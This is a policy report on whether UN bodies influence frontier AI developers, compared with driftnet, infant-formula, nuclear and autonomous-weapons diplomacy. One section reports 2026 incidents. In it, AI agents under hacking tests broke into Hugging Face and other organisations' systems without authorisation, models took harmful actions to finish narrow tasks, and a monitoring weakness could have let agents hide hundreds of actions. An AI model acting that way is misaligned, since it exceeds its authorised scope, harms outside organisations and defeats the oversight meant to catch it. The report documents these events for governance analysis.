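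Frontier AI gets a weak rating for precision because no UN text on it contains a demand as definite as "no large driftnets on the high seas after 31 December 1992". This is the easiest weakness to fix. An Assembly resolution could recommend that developers report serious incidents within a week, or let outside testers examine a model before release. The drafters would have to define a serious incident, which is harder than defining a large driftnet, and a more precise text might lose votes. But the driftnet resolution was very precise and still passed without a vote, after governments had spent two years collecting evidence under a weaker text.

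AI companies' conduct is harder to observe than driftnet fishing or formula marketing. A patrol aircraft can photograph a driftnet, and a formula advertisement has to be public to work, but a company can keep the results of a failed safety test private. A UN text could partly address this by asking for acts that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety report before each release, though outsiders would not know whether the report was honest. Companies might also shift risky work to where the rule didn't apply, as formula companies may have done with growing-up milks.

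The lack of an enforcer is the most serious gap. The United States had little driftnet fishing of its own to protect, and the countries it threatened sold it many other goods. With AI, the United States is home to most leading developers and opposes UN governance of them, and China also has developers to protect. The European Union could act through its market, as it has begun to do with its own AI rules, but its retreat on due diligence shows it can give way when companies and a large trading partner object.

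The infant formula case offers some hope, since Nestlé gave in to its customers without any powerful state forcing it. But Nestlé was an unusually easy target because it also sold coffee and chocolate to people who would never buy formula and could easily switch brands. Many people could drop a chatbot just as easily, but a hospital or bank that has built a model into its software would find it harder. The rating is partial because campaigners on frontier AI include prominent scientists and former employees of the developers. However, they have no boycott on the scale of Nestlé's and no UN standard that could set the terms for ending one.

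UN bodies have a better chance of getting developers to report incidents and accept outside tests than of getting them to limit capability, because a developer can report and test and still sell its models. Formula companies likewise gave up some kinds of promotion but kept their product, and world sales more than doubled over two decades, according to Devex. A long pause in training would be closer to what the driftnet fleets faced, and a developer that paused alone could lose its lead.

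Soft pressure usually produces partial compliance, and in these cases partial compliance did some good. When most driftnet fleets stopped, most of the dolphins they would have killed survived, even though Italy's boats carried on. All of these comparisons are weaker for frontier AI, where partial compliance might not be enough, and better drafting wouldn't change that. If loss of control over one very capable model could cause irreversible harm, care by nine developers out of ten might not prevent it.

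This objection is strongest for the worst dangers, about which scientists disagree, and weaker for misuse and smaller accidents. Each additional developer that shares its incident reports helps the others recognise the same fault, even if one company refuses.

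## What moves frontier developers, and does the UN figure in it?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The disclosure helped Anthropic discover, when it reviewed its own tests, that its Claude models had got into three organisations' systems without permission. After these accidents, both companies stopped part of their work and published their reasons. Those accounts are the best record so far of why a frontier developer changes its safety practice.

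### The attack and the pauses

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack.

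| Made public | What the company did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a coming model, that didn't meet new security rules | Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| 18 August | OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| 31 August | Anthropic had halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Unauthorised access by its own models |
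| 12 September | Anthropic promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match this | Safety work needs time to catch up |
| 25 September | OpenAI was pausing training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |

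The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software scores its attempts. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said Astra might reach "Critical", which is the top level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August after tightening security.

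OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff can't rule out a security breach within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI did not mention any government, law or UN body in its statement. A White House official said that the company had voluntarily told the administration about Astra's delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

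In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic similarly blamed its incidents on weak containment and on models that would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also played a part. On 4 August, it reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

Anthropic made some of its repairs before the summer's incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it found problems in more than a tenth of them. In August, shortly before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That argument concerned its most capable models as a whole, so it doesn't quite contradict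 the narrower pauses Anthropic disclosed two weeks later.

Employees added pressure in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that some workers at the leading companies were urging executives to pause development. On 12 September, within days of the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Anthropic promised alongside it to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

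Outsiders who already had access were promised at least one repair. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed the paused training on 1 October.

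### What UN officials asked of companies

On 6 July, five days before the attack began, Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* gives its three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

- No company should release it without safety testing specific to children and independent oversight.
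- No company should let it generate sexual images of children, and every company must detect, report and remove such images.
- If a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

The pledge is an official's appeal that no government has voted for, so it has less standing than an Assembly resolution. It also addresses a different danger from the one that worried OpenAI in August, since a company could follow all three rules and still lose control of an agent during a test. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems in the same speech, but he gave companies nothing to sign on that subject.

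Two weeks before the speech, he had asked every major AI company to publish its carbon, water and land use. He told the Dialogue that "a few companies have taken first steps", but he did not name them or claim that they had acted because he asked.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closer to addressing frontier safety. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and that he would urge companies in the coming days to reduce the risks, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he also asked the countries that host AI development to agree on international red lines.

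Türk wrote to states and AI developers a week later. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the letter called for urgent work through multilateral forums on a plan for governing advanced models, in line with human rights law. The newspaper mentions no particular test, deadline or limit, so a company could agree with the letter and carry on as before. The same day, Trump called warnings that AI threatens humanity a hoax.

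No frontier developer appears to have publicly signed Guterres's pledge or answered Türk's letter. The closest thing to a response came at the Paris Peace Forum's summit on children in Paris on 10 November. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, together with AI safety organisations, were due to pledge €8 million there for research and tools on AI and child development, according to The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026). The money would help researchers, but the pledge doesn't commit any developer to test a product before children use it.

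Companies had also accepted part of the UN's request long before Guterres made it. In April 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it was adopting principles against sexual harm to children, together with Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Thorn, a child protection organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, led the effort that produced the principles. The second rule of the UN pledge might therefore change very little for any of these companies that signed it.

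After the Dialogue, more than 100 organisations made a similar complaint about commitments in general. They told governments that there was "no shortage of principles, commitments, or guidance" on protecting children from AI, according to Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children’s safety*. They wanted governments to require testing and accountability by law.

### What the dates rule out

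Türk's letter can't have caused the promises about embedded evaluators, because Anthropic made its promise two days before he sent it. His speech came five days before Anthropic's promise, but in it he said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders", and his spokesperson cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence, according to the Bahraini news site GDN Online. So on this occasion, the influence seems to have gone mainly from the industry to the UN.

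OpenAI's late-September pause closely followed two UN events, but OpenAI said the reason was that the research model had gained internet access on 20 September, before either event. The Scientific Panel published its brief on the July attack on the 21st, Altman spoke to the Security Council on the 23rd, and by the 25th OpenAI had said that it was pausing. The attention in New York may still have made it more embarrassing to carry on training, though there is no direct evidence of this.

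The reasons companies give publicly for their changes are also incomplete. A company preparing to sell shares has little to gain from writing that it feared a lawsuit, a fine or its own staff, so OpenAI's silence about the UN doesn't prove that the UN had no effect. But the companies' explanations are specific and match the changes they made. OpenAI said that its agents had escaped, then improved isolation and monitoring. No UN request is similarly matched by a change in how a frontier developer trains or tests its models.

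### Pressure that comes with a penalty

The European Union gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, during OpenAI's slowdown. Several American states also have frontier AI laws. The table compares some of these laws with non-binding requests.

| Source of pressure | What it asks of developers | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
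| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | None |
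| Guterres's pledge, July 2026 | Child-safety tests and independent oversight | None |
| Türk's letter, September 2026 | Joint work on governing advanced models | None |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales would be $600 million, and the American fines are tiny by comparison. California's law could still have more effect than its penalty suggests, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can then enforce in court what was a voluntary promise. OpenAI assessed Astra under such a framework, so the law may have given the company an extra reason to take a "Critical" result seriously. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

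California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it didn't stop them. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody is killed or injured, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developer. In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to its newsletter *Pacing our model development*.

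The White House accord has no more legal force than a UN pledge. Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. But a president can influence government contracts and export rules, so an American company has more reason to keep a promise to him than one to the Secretary-General. Chinese developers don't have that incentive, and none of them signed the accord.

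Some of this oversight existed before the accord. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, already evaluates some of the large companies' models.

Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI after one of the company's agents had accessed a government health statistics database. A national parliament can usually summon a witness within its own country and insist on an answer. Neither the General Assembly nor the Security Council can do this to a company. A parliament has much less power over an executive in San Francisco, but OpenAI sells its products in Australia, and legislators who dislike the company's answers can change the law there.

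There is little evidence that legal penalties drove the 2026 pauses, since the companies didn't cite fines when they explained them. The laws' advantage over UN appeals is that they require routine conduct. A developer covered by California's law has to publish and follow a safety framework even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

### Why would a company ask the UN for rules?

Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for safeguards on 23 September, although their companies had just shown that they could slow down without being told to. Either the companies need common rules to slow down safely, or they want to look responsible by asking a body that is unlikely to bind them.

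There is good evidence that developers worry about slowing down alone. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, the Irish Times reports. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. According to the newspaper, one obstacle was companies' fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law, and another was that Chinese developers might overtake them.

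Anthropic's August statement fits this account. The company asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. After the Hugging Face attack, 1,171 researchers, engineers and executives, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, signed an open letter about controlling the pace of AI development. They asked the US administration to join international work on technical and legal rules, according to the Romanian report *Peste o mie de specialiști din industria AI cer reguli stricte*.

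The UN could help with only one of the two obstacles. An Assembly resolution wouldn't protect companies from an American competition lawsuit, so they need their own government for that. But an international agreement might make Chinese companies slow down at home, which no American law can do. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that both chief executives had called for the United States and China to discuss limits on AI before the Council meeting took place. Altman was also expected at a White House dinner for China's president the day after the meeting.

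Sceptics look instead at what the companies stood to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within the next year, and congressional elections were approaching. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as the use of AI in war.

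Sceptics can also point to Anthropic's record. The company once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, Axios reports. That makes its request for binding rules look less sincere. Both companies also kept developing more capable models while calling for a slowdown.

In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to that company's recent pause in training. Both companies have also appealed to governments, not only to weak bodies. In August, they were among more than 100 organisations whose letter asked governments to coordinate their defences against AI cyberattacks, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026).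 The letter also said frontier developers should provide significant funding, but gave no amounts.

OpenAI's request for a California rule is the hardest fact for the sceptics to explain, because California can fine the company. But OpenAI was already monitoring its models during training when it made the request, so the extra cost would fall mainly on rivals that weren't, much as the CFC ban suited DuPont. The rule could still make the industry safer.

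Company heads probably turn to governments because they need common rules. That doesn't explain why they would choose the UN, and their appearance there is weak evidence that they did, since France had convened the meeting. A better test will come when a government drafts a rule that would burden these companies, such as one giving an outside evaluator the power to delay a release.

### Influence through other people's laws

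The UN may have reached developers indirectly, through governments that repeat its wording. Guterres said in July that no company should release an AI system to children without testing. Dozens of states and the UN signed the Children First Declaration at the Paris summit. Speaking about the declaration in November, Macron said that no AI should reach children unless it had first been "tested, evaluated and therefore authorised". If a signatory state passes a law along these lines, developers that sell there will have to obey it.

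The similar wording doesn't prove that one text came from the other. By 7 July, the day after Guterres's speech, 17 countries including France had joined a coalition on children's rights and AI at the Global Dialogue, according to allAfrica's *New Coalition Puts Children's Rights At the Centre of the AI Age*. Several UN agencies were founding members. A coalition of that size takes more than a day to arrange, so the governments and the UN were probably developing the idea together. Macron had also begun his own discussions about digital technology and democracy more than a year before the Paris summit. The United States and China did not join the coalition, according to Mediafax's *ONU, UNICEF și peste 20 de state, coaliție pentru protectia copiilor*.

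The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a second route. In February 2026, Türk said that technology companies must follow them and that developers should assess the effects on human rights when they design and release AI systems (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). A UN working group on the Principles has observed that states are moving from voluntary AI guidelines to binding law (ReliefWeb, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*). That shift would help the Principles reach companies, but the working group's observation isn't evidence that the UN started it.

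This kind of influence would be easiest to recognise if a law copied an unusual detail. Many people have suggested testing AI before children use it, so a new testing rule would be weak evidence of UN influence. If Spain required independent oversight of those tests and its legislators cited Guterres's pledge, the UN would deserve some credit for what developers then did in Spain, even if no company mentioned it.

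## What does fragmented governance do to the UN's influence?

When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common rules in September 2026, Britain offered to pursue them through the G20. Two days later, the United States and China announced their own arrangement. Scholars call this fragmented governance, meaning that several institutions work on the same problem and none has authority over the others.

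### The other forums

| Forum | Members | Powers | Main output on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series, since 2023 | Whoever the host invites | Voluntary statements | Bletchley Declaration (2023), company promises in Seoul (2024) |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Voluntary texts | Code of conduct for developers (2023) |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Voluntary texts, by consensus | AI principles (2019); Britain presides in 2027 |
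| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Recommendations and data | AI principles (2019), public reports by companies on the G7 code |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others can join its AI treaty | Binds states that ratify | Framework Convention on AI (2024) |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its 2024 launch | None over companies | Joint tests of models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and its partners | None over companies so far | China's 2025 proposal for a body based in Shanghai |
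| US–China dialogue | Two | Whatever the two presidents agree | Incident channel, agreed in September 2026 |

Only the Council of Europe's convention is binding law, and it is a human rights treaty with large gaps for frontier safety. Each government can choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. The convention exempts national security and excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 might well have fallen outside the convention. The United States signed it in 2024 but isn't bound to carry it out unless it ratifies.

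China belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it is outside the G7, the OECD and the network of safety institutes. The Global Partnership on AI, which has since merged with the OECD's AI work, also left out China and Russia, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Competition to Cooperation*. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and the BRICS group of large emerging economies set up an AI study group. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

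The UN is itself fragmented. Its telecommunication agency, the ITU, adopts technical standards that can matter more to companies than a resolution from the Assembly or the Council. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt into products. Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to turn it into a testing system. A developer that wants to sell abroad may follow such a standard because customers ask for it. But whoever writes the benchmark also decides what counts as safe, and most small countries take no part in writing it.

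### The track between Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, and officials held a round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Official talks then lapsed for more than two years. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

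Chinese and US officials held a first session on AI that September, during trade negotiations in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counts the session as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results.

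The US and Chinese governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a bilateral channel for incidents, but they used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Both governments promised another meeting, by November according to the White House and in November according to China.

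More seriously, neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which events would be grave enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped and attacked a Chinese company, Beijing could reasonably decide that Washington didn't need to know.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

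That meeting took place on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

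The next day, American officials claimed more than either government had put in writing:

- Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no content or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
- Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

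No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

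When the presidents spoke again in Shenzhen, they discussed AI, which could count as the exchange due by November. But by late November neither government appeared to have announced a session at which officials compared testing methods, or to have said that the incident channel was working. No notification under the September deal is publicly known.

The US-China AI dialogue could easily stop again. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. If the dialogue remains part of the trade consultations, a trade dispute could end both. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

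### One central body or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the main arguments for and against centralisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of environmental, trade and security institutions. A central body would carry more political weight, and states would not have to follow many separate processes. But large institutions are slow, and a badly designed one is hard to repair. Also, the more states a body includes, the weaker the rules that all of them will accept.

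"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised? Design Lessons from History" concluded that a well-designed central body might help, but that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation. It expected fragmentation to persist for now, and recommended watching whether the separate institutions organised themselves.

Institutions have sometimes extended or followed up on AI texts written by a small group of countries. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20 adopted principles drawn from them, which brought in China and Russia. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers in 2023, and the OECD then built a system for companies to report on how they apply it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first to file reports, in 2025.

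The AI summits and the UN have also duplicated work. The summits have their own scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The UN's Scientific Panel published its first report five months later. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Having two reports does little harm, and the UN's may reach governments that ignored the other, but both take up the time of a small number of specialists.

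Some later scholars have given up on a single central body and looked for ways to connect separate institutions. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Cameron Kerry and colleagues argue for a network of institutions with overlapping roles. A network suits technical work such as comparing test methods, but it is less convincing for handling a dangerous incident, because no particular institution has the duty to raise the alarm.

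### How fragmentation weakens the UN

States can take each subject to the forum where they have the most control. Tech Policy Press describes this with the political scientist Robert Keohane's term "contested multilateralism", in which governments that dislike one institution move to another or create a rival. Within a week in September 2026, the United States rejected global governance in the Security Council, made a deal with China, and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. China supports the UN's processes, but it is also building its own organisation and bargaining directly with Washington. The Assembly is left with the general discussion, while states use other forums for the matters most likely to affect a developer's conduct.

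A country that objects also loses very little by staying out. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, though about 60 countries, including China, signed it. Neither lost its seat in any other forum, and Britain's safety institute went on testing models with its partners. Moving AI governance into one institution wouldn't fix this by itself, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement without penalty. Leaving has serious consequences only when a forum controls something the objecting country wants, as the ozone treaty did with trade.

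The texts also differ on incident reporting. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting an incident, and the US–China channel has no public deadline or definition. One escaped agent could therefore trigger three procedures that each classify the event differently. The UN could help by recommending a common definition, but with so many texts available, a company can point to one it already satisfies.

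Small delegations can't keep up with all the meetings on AI. In July 2026 the Global Dialogue, the ITU's summit and the Shanghai conference took place within two weeks. In November AI came up at the climate conference in Turkey, a Paris summit on children, talks on autonomous weapons and a Security Council debate. A foreign ministry with a single technology official has to skip most of these, and it may not learn in time which one mattered. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that overlapping institutions tend to favour powerful states because they can afford the specialists to work in all of them.

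Fragmentation helps the UN's aims, if not its influence, because one objector cannot stop all the work when no forum controls AI governance. American opposition to the Scientific Panel had no effect on European law, and a veto in the Security Council would not affect the G20.

### The case that the UN is the wrong place

Critics say that the UN is slow, that its universal membership weakens its texts, that the veto blocks its only strong body, the Security Council, and that its diplomats are removed from the technical work. Evidence supports all of these criticisms. Governments promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and received its first report 22 months later. Stokel-Walker reports that even a UN official, ITU deputy head Tomas Lamanauskas, said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

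The American government instead wants each country to develop its own expertise and institutions, with international cooperation focused on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). That would work reasonably well for Britain or Japan, which already have institutes that test frontier models, but a country with few AI researchers would still depend on what others chose to share.

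The best evidence for a smaller forum comes from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. There, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. These frameworks describe which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do about them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of that February, and xAI published a draft.

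The summit commitment does well on both parts of the test of influence. Companies published new frameworks, and the timing suggests that the deadline was the reason, since no law yet required them. The summit deserves less credit for OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which already existed, and some signatories missed the deadline. Publishing a framework also doesn't prove that a company follows it. Even so, no UN text on AI has had a comparable result.

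The summits then moved away from safety. The Paris meeting concentrated on investment and adoption, and the series had no permanent staff to check whether developers' safety frameworks were any good. The frameworks have survived because California's law made them compulsory for large developers. The UN is slower to start, but its Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet again in 2027 whether or not the host is interested in safety.

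### The case that the UN is needed

Supporters' first argument is legitimacy. People in every country bear the risks of frontier AI, and most of their governments have no seat in the G7 or the OECD. The G20 is broader, but its host controls the invitations. In November 2025 Trump said that South Africa, a full member, would not be invited to the Miami summit. A rule written by a small group of governments may also meet resistance from those that had no part in it, as the Security Council's resolution 1540 did.

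Membership also affects whom a country can turn to after an AI incident. The US–China channel would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent got into its health database, because Australia isn't part of that channel. Australia belongs to the network of safety institutes, so it could call on the other members. Peru or Bangladesh would not have had even that option, because neither was among the network's founders. Kenya was the only founder that was a developing country in Africa or Latin America.

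The UN's directory of cyber contacts is the closest thing most governments have to an alarm system, and a smaller group of countries could not easily have produced a list that covers so many. But the directory doesn't oblige the United States to warn anyone, or OpenAI to tell the United States. This example bears out both the supporters' point about the UN's reach and the critics' complaint that the UN delivers little.

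The Center on International Cooperation suggested using the UN to link separate deals on frontier AI, but nobody has done so yet. Linking them would require the governments that made a deal to want others in it.

### Would a US–China deal make the UN irrelevant?

Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for managing risk outside the UN. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963. It served its purpose without the UN, and the two countries had no reason to open it to other countries.

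Agreement between the superpowers made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, and the UN helped make it acceptable to other countries. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then obtained changes, including a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The General Assembly endorsed the revised treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and nearly every country eventually joined.

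The AI incident channel looks more like the 1963 link. If it works, it could prevent a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers, but other countries would learn about an incident only if one of the two told them. The exchange on testing that Bessent described is a better candidate for extension. A shared method for checking whether a model can help build a biological weapon would be useful to any government, and publishing parts of it need not reveal military secrets. The American security think tank CNAS (2024) had already singled out testing standards as politically achievable for the two countries, partly because they mostly concern civilian technology.

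Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the United States and China need to build the foundation for a global conversation. The Assembly's record supports him, since its AI resolutions passed most easily when the two countries backed each other's texts. An agreed US–China text on testing or incidents could probably pass the Assembly quickly, and it would cover the states where most frontier developers are based.

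The current American government doesn't want to bring a joint text with China to the UN. Trump spoke of guardrails for "the two of us", and at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. China might be more willing, but it could hardly do so alone. A bilateral deal could even weaken the UN in the short term, by letting both governments tell other countries that they are already handling the matter.

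Other states would have some bargaining power if the two states did ask for their support. In 1968 they obtained a promise on disarmament and access to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, their demands would almost certainly include computing power and training, which developing countries have requested throughout the UN's work on the subject. A testing standard that came with help to use it would give those countries a reason to sign and give the UN a practical role beyond holding debates.

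## Could UN debate lead to binding rules on frontier AI?

The nearest test case is the UN's effort to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Some use AI and some don't, but a drone whose remote pilot makes the targeting decisions doesn't count as one (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with add-on agreements, called protocols, for particular types of weapon such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After twelve years of talks, the parties still haven't agreed to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

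### How consensus shaped the result

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. In December 2021, most of them wanted to start negotiating binding rules. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference instead gave experts ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider "possible measures". An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct got little support.

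Supporters of a treaty then went to the General Assembly, where they could win a vote. In 2023 its First Committee approved a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted in favour, but the text mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views. In October 2026 the committee approved a call for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States was one of five states against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Support therefore held steady as the request became stronger, but the leading military power moved from support to opposition.

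The vote did not bind the parties to the convention, who met in Geneva the following month. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The parties agreed on 21 November that experts would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

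Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She has a point, because the experts' task has moved from considering possible measures in 2021 to writing an instrument now. They had also agreed on some of its elements before the conference, though only by leaving open whether it would be legally binding. But the parties will have to accept the result by consensus in 2028, so the states that blocked negotiations this year can block the result too.

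### Treaties without the main military powers

Governments have got round this problem several times by negotiating somewhere else, as they did for the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on landmines but couldn't agree to ban antipersonnel mines, which people set off by stepping on them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the UN. They met in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and they rejected the exceptions the United States wanted. That December, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

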